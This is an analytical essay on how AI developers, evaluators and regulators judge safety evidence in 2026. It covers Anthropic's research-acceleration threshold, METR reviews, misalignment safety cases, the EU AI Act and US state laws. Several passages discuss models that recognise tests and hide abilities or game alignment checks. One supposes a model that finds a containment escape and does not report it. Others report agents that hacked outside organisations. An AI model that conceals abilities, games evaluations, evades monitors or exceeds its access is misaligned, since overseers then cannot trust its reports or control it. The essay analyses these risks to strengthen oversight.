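When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it replaced the question about an entry-level researcher with one about the speed of progress. AI would meet the new threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, which is harder if experiments still take time to run.

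In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) sets out the current version, which a company can meet in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff without costing much more. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, since more staff or chips could also speed up progress. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

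This approach doesn't require a test that the latest model fails, but a change in pace takes time to become visible. For example, an index of AI ability might normally rise 10 points a year, with individual models scoring up to 4 points above or below the trend. If the pace doubled, models would be only 2.5 points above the old trend after three months, which could easily be chance. The gap would take almost five months to exceed 4 points, and the research behind those models would have happened earlier.

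In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but it thought its models had become a key reason the faster pace was continuing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident than before, partly because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

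In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

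METR based this view on a larger investigation. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that METR examined internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is less informative about work whose success is hard to define, such as choosing a research direction.

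The interval around METR's estimate runs from about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI). Since 2 is near the middle of that range, there is roughly an even chance that the pace has doubled. The evidence for some acceleration is much stronger, because the whole interval lies above 1. METR also thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

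Outsiders would have found this hard to detect. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's unreleased models make that interpretation much less plausible. Estimates rose as more of these models became available, from at least 1.5 in the late September system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.9 in November. Part of that rise may reflect better data rather than a further change in pace.

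METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautions that much of the evidence METR could not publish had several plausible interpretations. METR staff drew different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she did not present this as METR's official view.

The practical difference between 1.97 and 2 is negligible, but they fall on different sides of the policy's threshold. Anthropic's 2025 rule for doubtful cases would have settled the question, because nobody could rule out a doubling on this evidence. Without that rule, the company had to decide whether it believed it had crossed the threshold.

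### Meeting the threshold in advance

Anthropic announced its decision in the paperwork for its stock-market flotation. On 26 October 2026 it warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened once and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met.

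The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the expected course of research.

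Using a forecast makes sense when measurements lag. If Anthropic waited for a clear doubling in its benchmark trend, the faster research would have been under way for months before any new precautions began. The reasoning about unequal errors also supports declaring such a threshold early if a late declaration would do much more harm than a premature one. An early declaration burdens Anthropic less than it would have under the old policy. The company plans closer records of critical development work, AI monitoring of staff and models for threatening behaviour, and more systematic alignment assessments, but it has promised to delay development only under narrow conditions.

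But a forecast is harder to check. Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. If progress has not doubled by the end of 2027, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong or merely early. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them.

The risk of lawsuits may also have influenced the announcement. A company selling shares can be sued if it fails to disclose an important risk, which gives it a reason beyond its safety policy to declare one early. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and it promised further reports.

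### The argument against misalignment

Faster research is more dangerous if the AI systems doing it are misaligned, meaning they have goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's earlier policy therefore required a safety case about misalignment once a model crossed the lower research threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such a case for every clearly more capable model, even if it did not think the model had crossed the threshold. That way, it did not have to rely entirely on uncertain judgments that its models were below the threshold.

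Anthropic had already practised with a pilot report in 2025. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman recounts that an internal team and METR each checked the evidence. Both disagreed with some details but accepted that Anthropic had shown the risk was very low.

The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is much more elaborate. It runs to 186 pages and assesses the company's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The argument has eight claims, which distinguish pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's conduct generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations. The right-hand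 column gives the kind of evidence each claim needs.

| Anthropic's claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests in which models fail to act or reason secretly |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Misconduct that Anthropic has found and can judge |
| 3. Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Past models, training experiments, the training record and audits |
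| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low | Audits that cover enough dangerous situations |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring, security and review of the models' code |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | The same safeguards, against a model that is generally misaligned |
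| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | People having thought of the important routes to harm |
| 8. The risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Control over anyone who could train a model to be harmful |

Null results matter most in the first, third and fourth claims. Anthropic did not find strong covert abilities or severe hidden misalignment, and has to argue that it would probably have found them if they existed. The second claim instead starts from misconduct that Anthropic has observed, so the dispute is about how much harm that misconduct could do.

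The third claim is especially important because Anthropic has less confidence in its safeguards if that claim is false. It thinks they are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from the milder kinds of misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model has a pervasive fault that nobody knows about.

### Combining weak evidence

Anthropic supports its third claim with four arguments, none of which it considers strong enough alone. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment each lead it to judge hidden pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained these particular models each lead it to a weaker judgement of "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments lead Anthropic to conclude that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

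Relying on several weak checks together can be sound reasoning. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing any one check and an acceptable model always passes. Passing one check is weak evidence that a model is acceptable, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5. But if the checks are independent, a dangerous model passes all four only one time in 16. Someone who initially thought a model had a 50% chance of being dangerous would lower that estimate to about 6% after it passed all four.

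Now suppose that 20% of dangerous models pass every check because they recognise each one as a test. The other dangerous models pass each check 37.5% of the time, so a dangerous model still has a 50% chance of passing any one check. Passing one check is as strong evidence of safety as before, but passing all of them is much weaker evidence. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous after it passes every check.

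| Checks passed | Checks are independent | Checks share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 24% |
| 4 | 6% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |

If models can defeat every check by recognising that they are being tested, going from four checks to ten lowers the chance of danger by almost nothing, because the dangerous models that don't recognise the tests have mostly been caught already. Adding one check that is just as weak but that test recognition can't defeat would lower the chance from 18% to about 10%. A different kind of evidence would therefore strengthen a safety case more than another audit.

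Several of Anthropic's arguments could share a flaw. Its experience with earlier models is reassuring only if it would have noticed their faults, and it looked for them with similar audits. If models were better at hiding their abilities than Anthropic believes, that would undermine both the first claim and the audits. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with more widespread evaluation awareness and sudden changes as models grow.

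Training could create another shared flaw. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have trained their models to behave well or only to do well on alignment tests. If the training taught models to game one such test, it may have affected their results on others. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes in the argument but is not an independent check on whether Claude models share a fault.

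A shared flaw can affect the safeguards too, so treating them as independent can make the risk look too small. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 2% chance of hidden pervasive misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it existed. The chance that misalignment exists and gets past the safeguards is then 0.8%. But if models are better at concealment than expected, the chance of hidden misalignment might be 10%, and the safeguards might work only 20% of the time because they too depend on noticing what a model does. The chance of failure would then be 8%, ten times higher.

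The Mythos 5 incident tested part of this argument within weeks of the report's 15 July cut-off. It looked like context-dependent misalignment that the audits had missed, so it is mainly relevant to the claims that such misalignment would do little harm and that safeguards would probably contain it.

Anthropic later searched the model's training for the cause of its biased reasoning during the incident but could not identify a single cause. This weakens the argument from the training record, because if the company can't fully trace a fault it knows about, its review is limited evidence that no unknown fault exists.

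### METR's October review

In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument before most of the acceleration findings appeared. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

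METR's review was relatively light and based only on the internal version of the report, but examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the public evidence suggested. The claims about safeguards depend heavily on monitoring, so the argument is less likely to hold if the assessment of the models themselves is wrong.

METR's conclusion will also hold only for a limited time. Weak models can be safe despite poor safeguards and uncertain goals, because they could not carry out a catastrophic plan. To keep using that argument, evaluators have to show that each new model is still too weak, and METR already could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities with its hardest tasks. If the pace of progress has roughly doubled, the argument will stop holding sooner.

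Agreement on a low risk rating can therefore hide a change in how strong the evidence is. In 2025, METR accepted that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low. By October 2026, METR still agreed that the risk was probably low, but no longer thought Anthropic had adequate evidence to rule out the underlying fault.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it would require a review before staff could start using a research model and again before release. This fits how risk changes during development. A model in a sealed research environment can do little harm even if misaligned, so a case for continuing to study it can rest mostly on containment, but a case for letting thousands of employees use it needs more evidence about how it behaves.

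OpenAI has also relied on its models' limits. It has argued in its system cards that the models can't work autonomously for long periods and therefore don't yet need the safeguards it would require for highly capable misaligned models. Like METR's reason for accepting Anthropic's rating, this argument will hold only for a limited time. As models improve, OpenAI will have to show that it can control them.

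Some of its new controls can be tested more directly than a model's intentions. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Engineers can cut a connection and check that no data gets through, or give the order and time the response. Even if a model recognised the test, it could not slow a well-designed switch, so this evidence is at least partly independent of the alignment audits.

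It is not completely independent, though, because OpenAI uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment. If one found a way out and did not report it, the company would record a null result, for the same reason that a deceptive model might pass an audit. Human attackers and older models could check separately, but they might be too weak to find the same way out. The 35 seconds also begin only when a person or system gives the order, so a fast switch offers little protection against misconduct the monitors have missed.

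## What evidence do laws and government bodies ask for?

Governments have mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, but some now regulate how developers justify that decision. The rules and guidelines differ on who must show what, what evidence must support a null result, and which positive findings create a duty to act. The European Union has the most demanding rules, and it gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

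### The AI Act and its code

The EU's AI Act is binding, and its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models. The central duties are in Article 55, which requires companies to evaluate these models using methods "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks.

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires companies that don't sign to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing does not conclusively prove compliance. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research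 centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

The code always covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. For each one, the company defines measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that the risk is acceptable. The company may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable.

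This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Barnett and Thiergart proposed. A company that finds its results ambiguous has not yet made the required determination. But the company also decides what counts as acceptable, and the code lets it estimate the risk in a single word such as "moderate". So two companies with the same test results could reach opposite decisions and both follow the code.

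By the time it releases the model, the company must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The office therefore reviews the justification but does not license the model.

### Safety margins

When a company compares a model with its tiers, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and attackers getting around safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at 60% on a test and a new model scores 52%. If better tools have typically raised earlier models' scores by 10 points within a few months, the company should not treat the new model as below the tier.

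The code does not specify how large the margin should be, only that it be "appropriate for the systemic risk". This avoids the problem that led Anthropic to drop its own fixed margin, but it also means the AI Office has no number to check. The office can still ask whether the company used its own record of past underestimates.

Every uncertainty the code lists could lead a company to underestimate the danger. The code makes no allowance for tests that exaggerate the danger, so a borderline result will tend to count against the model.

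### What has to support a null result

Samwald and colleagues require evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test itself. Companies can show it with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. For external validity, they can document how the test differs from real use. Reproducibility means others can get the same result.

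These standards apply to all findings, but statistical power and the rules on elicitation matter mainly for null results. Evaluators must minimise the risk that the model underperforms, including deliberately, and must at least match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about. They must also give the model the tools it is likely to have once deployed.

The code also requires that evaluators have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and enough engineering help to find software bugs or refusals that lower the model's scores. For most risks, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests. That is enough for most automated tests but half as long as Active Site's laboratory trial with novices. The code lists such trials as a possible method but does not require them.

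The company's report must include all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Five samples would reveal a very common fault but could easily miss a less common one. If a model remarked in 10% of its transcripts that it was being tested, five random transcripts would contain no such remark 59% of the time, and thirty would contain none 4% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, so it can best use the first five to decide whether to.

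### Outside evaluators and the lighter route

Independent external evaluators must also evaluate the model, with the same quality of access, time and information as the company's own staff. A company can proceed without them if it searches early and fails to find anyone qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company can also skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. The new model must not introduce a materially different route to harm or have any known feature that would materially increase the risk. Its scores on all relevant benchmarks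 must be no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".

The margin of error largely determines who can use this route. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as its reference and the company compares them on ten independent benchmarks. With no margin, the new model has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring no higher on all ten. A margin of two standard errors raises that chance to 79%. But on a 200-question benchmark where both models score around 80%, two standard errors are about 8 percentage points, which is not negligible. Reducing that margin to 1 point would require about 12,800 questions, or fewer if the company compared the models' answers question by question.

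A wide margin can let through models that really are more capable. A new model that is better by one standard error on every benchmark still has an 18% chance of passing all ten comparisons with the wider margin. The code also includes a separate instruction for companies to add a safety margin for measurement error, which should make the comparison stricter, but no explanation of how to reconcile the two margins.

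Another weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can qualify as a reference model without a full assessment under the code. The main protection is that a reference model can lose its status, after which the company has six months to find another or do all the work it had skipped.

### Findings that create a duty

If a company determines that the risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. It can also restrict, withhold or recall the model. A company must update its report when something seriously undermines its justification, such as the discovery of better test methods. A near miss involving a similar model also counts, so one company's incident can oblige another to reconsider a null result.

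Companies must report serious incidents on much weaker evidence. A reasonable suspicion that a model led to the harm is enough. The first report is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious damage to health or property. Under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. The lower standard is sensible because a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken recall.

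### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which runs the AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Each of its enforcement powers has its own condition for use.

| What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
|---|---|
| Demand information | A stated legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluate a model | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
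| Request safeguards | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A judgement that this is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Order emergency measures before opening a case | An urgent risk of serious harm and a preliminary finding of a breach |

The wording on safeguards comes from the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission must find evidence of danger before it can request safeguards, whereas the code requires the company to find evidence of safety before release. If neither is sure whether a model is safe, the company should not release it, but the Commission may lack grounds to request safeguards once the model is out. The Commission could still act against the company for failing to assess the risk properly.

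The European Commission can get much deeper access than most outside evaluators. The Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and ask for source code. Under the detailed regulation, in force since 10 August and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), access can extend to the model's weights and to everything the company's employees can see. The Commission can also require a company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for a developer to learn the questions and train its next model on them.

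Before August, the Commission relied more on companies' cooperation. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Now the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, and refusing information or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself.

Using these powers takes skilled staff. Before the powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The code's drafters had called for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall.

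### The planned investigations

The first major test of the Act concerns the hacking incidents of summer 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Commission officials confirmed on 31 July that they were talking to both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

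Formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research before release. MLex (2026) describes the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face as unreleased. If the exemption is read broadly, the Commission could have no case under the Act even with overwhelming evidence that such a model was dangerous.

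One argument against that reading is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that attacks a real company is operating in the real world, even if nobody intended it to. But the exclusion may have been meant only for deliberate trials, and lawyers disagree about whether an escape counts as real-world testing.

The other argument is that a company may have placed a model on the market by using it internally. The European Commission's *General AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. A model that already helps staff with their daily work might therefore fall under the Act before its release. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a model that has only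 been run in tests.

The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the two companies' testing, might count as placement on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act would need updating if the exemption covers such incidents. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this, because it includes risks that stem from "the development" of a model.

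Lawyers also disagree about how much the Commission could do if it won. Article 93, as published on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the August regulation allows it to block a model in an emergency. These powers appear to contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, who told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market and that its strongest power is to impose fines. He is more persuasive when he argues that a restriction may achieve little in practice if people can still get the model online.

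### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is also binding, but it mostly requires developers to disclose their methods and follow their own commitments. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outsiders took part.

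The law forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It sets no standard for elicitation, sample size or statistical power, so it discourages exaggerated claims more than weak tests. A developer that tried twenty prompts and then announced that its model could not help anyone make a weapon might break this rule, but it probably would not if it reported the twenty prompts and claimed nothing more.

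A developer must add safeguards after a positive finding only if its own framework requires it to. The developer can change the framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count, which avoids penalising developers for running such tests.

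California's law explicitly covers internal use. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from this use and send the state summaries of their assessments, normally every three months. This would make it harder for developers to argue that their duties begin only at release. But the state's incident rules are narrower than Europe's. A break-in that injured nobody would usually have to involve that kind of deception to qualify as an incident, while the EU code covers any serious cybersecurity breach.

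The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". This would have made strong evidence of danger a legal reason to withhold a model, though courts would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

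### Guidance from NIST

The US standards agency NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation offer voluntary guidance to developers. In January 2026 the centre published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. It advises evaluators to state the uncertainty in their results and to limit their claims to what the test measured.

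Suppose a model fails all 50 tasks in a hacking benchmark. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind, an evaluator can use the rule of three to report that the model's success rate on similar tasks, with the same tools, is probably below 6%. To claim that the model cannot attack a company's network, the evaluator would also need evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks and that better tools would not help. Similarly, solving all 50 tasks would show that a model can solve such tasks, but would not by itself show that it could break into a well-defended company.

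Neither the draft nor Keller and colleagues' statistical paper for NIST requires a developer to act on a dangerous result. Both may still gain some legal force indirectly, because California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practice into their frameworks.

### Can a government certify a model as safe?

After its first year of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute concluded in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it could not certify models as safe, because the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to provide confident assurance. The institute thought such tests could still check companies' claims, find weaknesses and keep the government informed.

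One reason was that the institute believed it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the upper limit of what a determined attacker could elicit from a model. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Models' hacking skills varied so much between areas that a low score in one was not enough to judge the rest.

It planned to test models in three stages. Automated tests would take a few days and look for problems. A worrying result would lead to one or two weeks of closer work by hand, and a large jump in ability could lead to several weeks of expert testing, including trials with people. This saves effort, but makes a null result at the first stage very important, because it ends the testing. If the automated tests missed 20% of dangerous models, the whole process would miss at least 20%, however good the later stages were. The AI Security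 Institute listed this as an open scientific question. Evaluators could measure how often the first stage misses dangerous models by running the later stages on a random sample of the models that passed it.

The institute hoped to eventually define in advance which results would put a model above a danger threshold. Its 2026 guidance on technical best practice is still only advisory. The institute's tests can influence a developer's decision, as the Mythos 5 investigation showed, but a clean result is not government approval.

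## Which results are published, and can outsiders check them?

The European Commission can now order a developer to hand over its test records. Almost everyone else has to judge a model from what its developer and a few outside reviewers publish, and they can learn little from a score alone.

Readers need to know the sample size to interpret a reported rate. Suppose a company reports that 2% of a model's answers in a test were harmful. If that means 1 answer in 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to about 11%. If it means 20 in 1,000, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. Readers also need to know how hard the evaluators tried to bring out the behaviour, whether the safeguards were on, and how a comparison group did, such as an older model or people working without a model. To tell whether the test could have counted against the model, they need to know which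 result would have changed the company's conclusion.

In its account of the July 2026 hacking incident, Anthropic reports the number of runs and the number in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds, and states that the cyber safeguards were off. Readers can therefore calculate how uncertain the 21% rate is, and they know it applies to the model without those safeguards.

### Scores without reasons

In 2025, AI companies often published good evidence of what their models scored but almost no evidence that those scores indicated safety. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI gave its o3 model four biology tests. The model came close to the maximum score on the first and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of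 meaningfully helping novices, and did not explain what score would have meant they had crossed that threshold.

Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without any human scores, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of Claude Sonnet 4's tests, including the uplift factor of 5 that no plan could have reached, but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which ones its conclusion depended on.

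For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic stated that its LAB-Bench test was too easy to count as a valid rule-out. Its report on the Claude 4 models placed them below the threshold, and Stein-Perlman found no such warning in it.

A conclusion can be correct even when it is poorly explained. Stein-Perlman accepts that DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety. Meta ruled out dangerous hacking skills after tests with very poor elicitation, and other researchers raised the score on one set of those tests from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests were not good evidence for that conclusion.

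The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating with several attempts allowed. A model that solves a task 15% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts, so a change in scoring alone can produce a gap of this size. Stein-Perlman describes the elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because companies reveal too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show that companies sometimes badly underestimated their models, but not how often.

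System cards from late 2026 partly correct this fault. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each of the four biology tests behind its "High" classification, so readers can check that three of the results pass if refusals count as correct. But because the final decision depends on judgement, readers cannot tell whether two passes would have changed it.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR that lists the evidence METR used, so readers can see how much of it came from Anthropic. The card for Mythos 5.2 is weaker on evaluation awareness, because Anthropic barely estimated how much it affected the results.

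### What a complete report would contain

Kaur checked nine public disclosures about frontier models for the most basic numbers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harms and trials. That must be the figure in the Claude 2 model card, four prompts out of 328. Even there, Kaur could not find how similar the answers to related prompts were. Kaur calls this review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately, so it is better evidence of a common gap in reporting than of how any one company performs.

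Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer would complete for each type of harm before using a null result in a safety case. Some fields are simple, such as the number of trials, the number of harms and whether a trial means one prompt or a campaign by an expert. Others cover the strength of the evidence, including how often the same procedure succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The developer would then state the strongest claim that the test supports. If the harm is too rare for any feasible test, the developer would have to say so and identify the other evidence it relies on.

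Laboratories already have the counts, but few seem to have measured the success rates, so Kaur is too optimistic in saying that they hold all the data they would need. A developer could fill in the counts today and mark the other fields as unknown, which would help readers judge how far to trust the result.

McCaslin and colleagues' 2025 STREAM standard takes a more descriptive approach to chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to explain how a test relates to a real threat, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, what the model and a human or other baseline scored, and how they interpreted the results. The team consulted 23 experts and supplied a three-page template. STREAM works for both positive findings and null results. Kaur's template is only for null results, and a positive finding would need different fields, such as whether anyone had reproduced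 it and how often the grader raises false alarms.

Kaur also proposes that, before seeing any results, developers register the harms they will test for, the rates they want to detect and their decision criteria. Independent bodies would keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train models on them.

### Before and after safeguards

A result can also mislead readers who do not know whether the safeguards were on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test a model with and without its safeguards and publish both results. The test without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by bypassing them or stealing the weights, and the test with safeguards shows whether they work.

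In July 2025, few companies were publishing safety results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had published results for "low-refusal" versions of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term. Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards. Meta had disclosed little more than that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

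To show why both results matter, researchers gave four models a set of chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the filters. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
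| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A reader who saw only the knowledge column would treat o1 and GPT-4o alike, although GPT-4o complied far more often. With only the compliance column, the reader would miss that a thief who stole o1's weights would have a more knowledgeable model than one who stole Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Bowen and colleagues suggest that o1 appeared safe to offer online as long as OpenAI kept its weights secure. That conclusion depends on their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they chose arbitrarily as an illustration. Even a compliance rate of 15% may not be reassuring, because an attacker who tried ten rewordings would get an answer about 80% of the time if each had an independent 15% chance of success.

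### What selective publication can do

Even complete reports can mislead if developers or researchers choose which ones to publish. Suppose a developer runs ten independent tests on a model. Each test would catch a dangerous model half the time, and an acceptable model would pass them all. A dangerous model would fail about five. If the developer publishes only the five passes, each one halves a reader's odds that the model is dangerous, and together they cut those odds by a factor of 32, even though the unpublished failures would have proved that it was.

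Selective publication can also distort the record in the other direction. If 20 research teams look for a tendency that a model doesn't have, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to find it. If the other teams think their null results are too dull to publish, readers will see only the false alarm.

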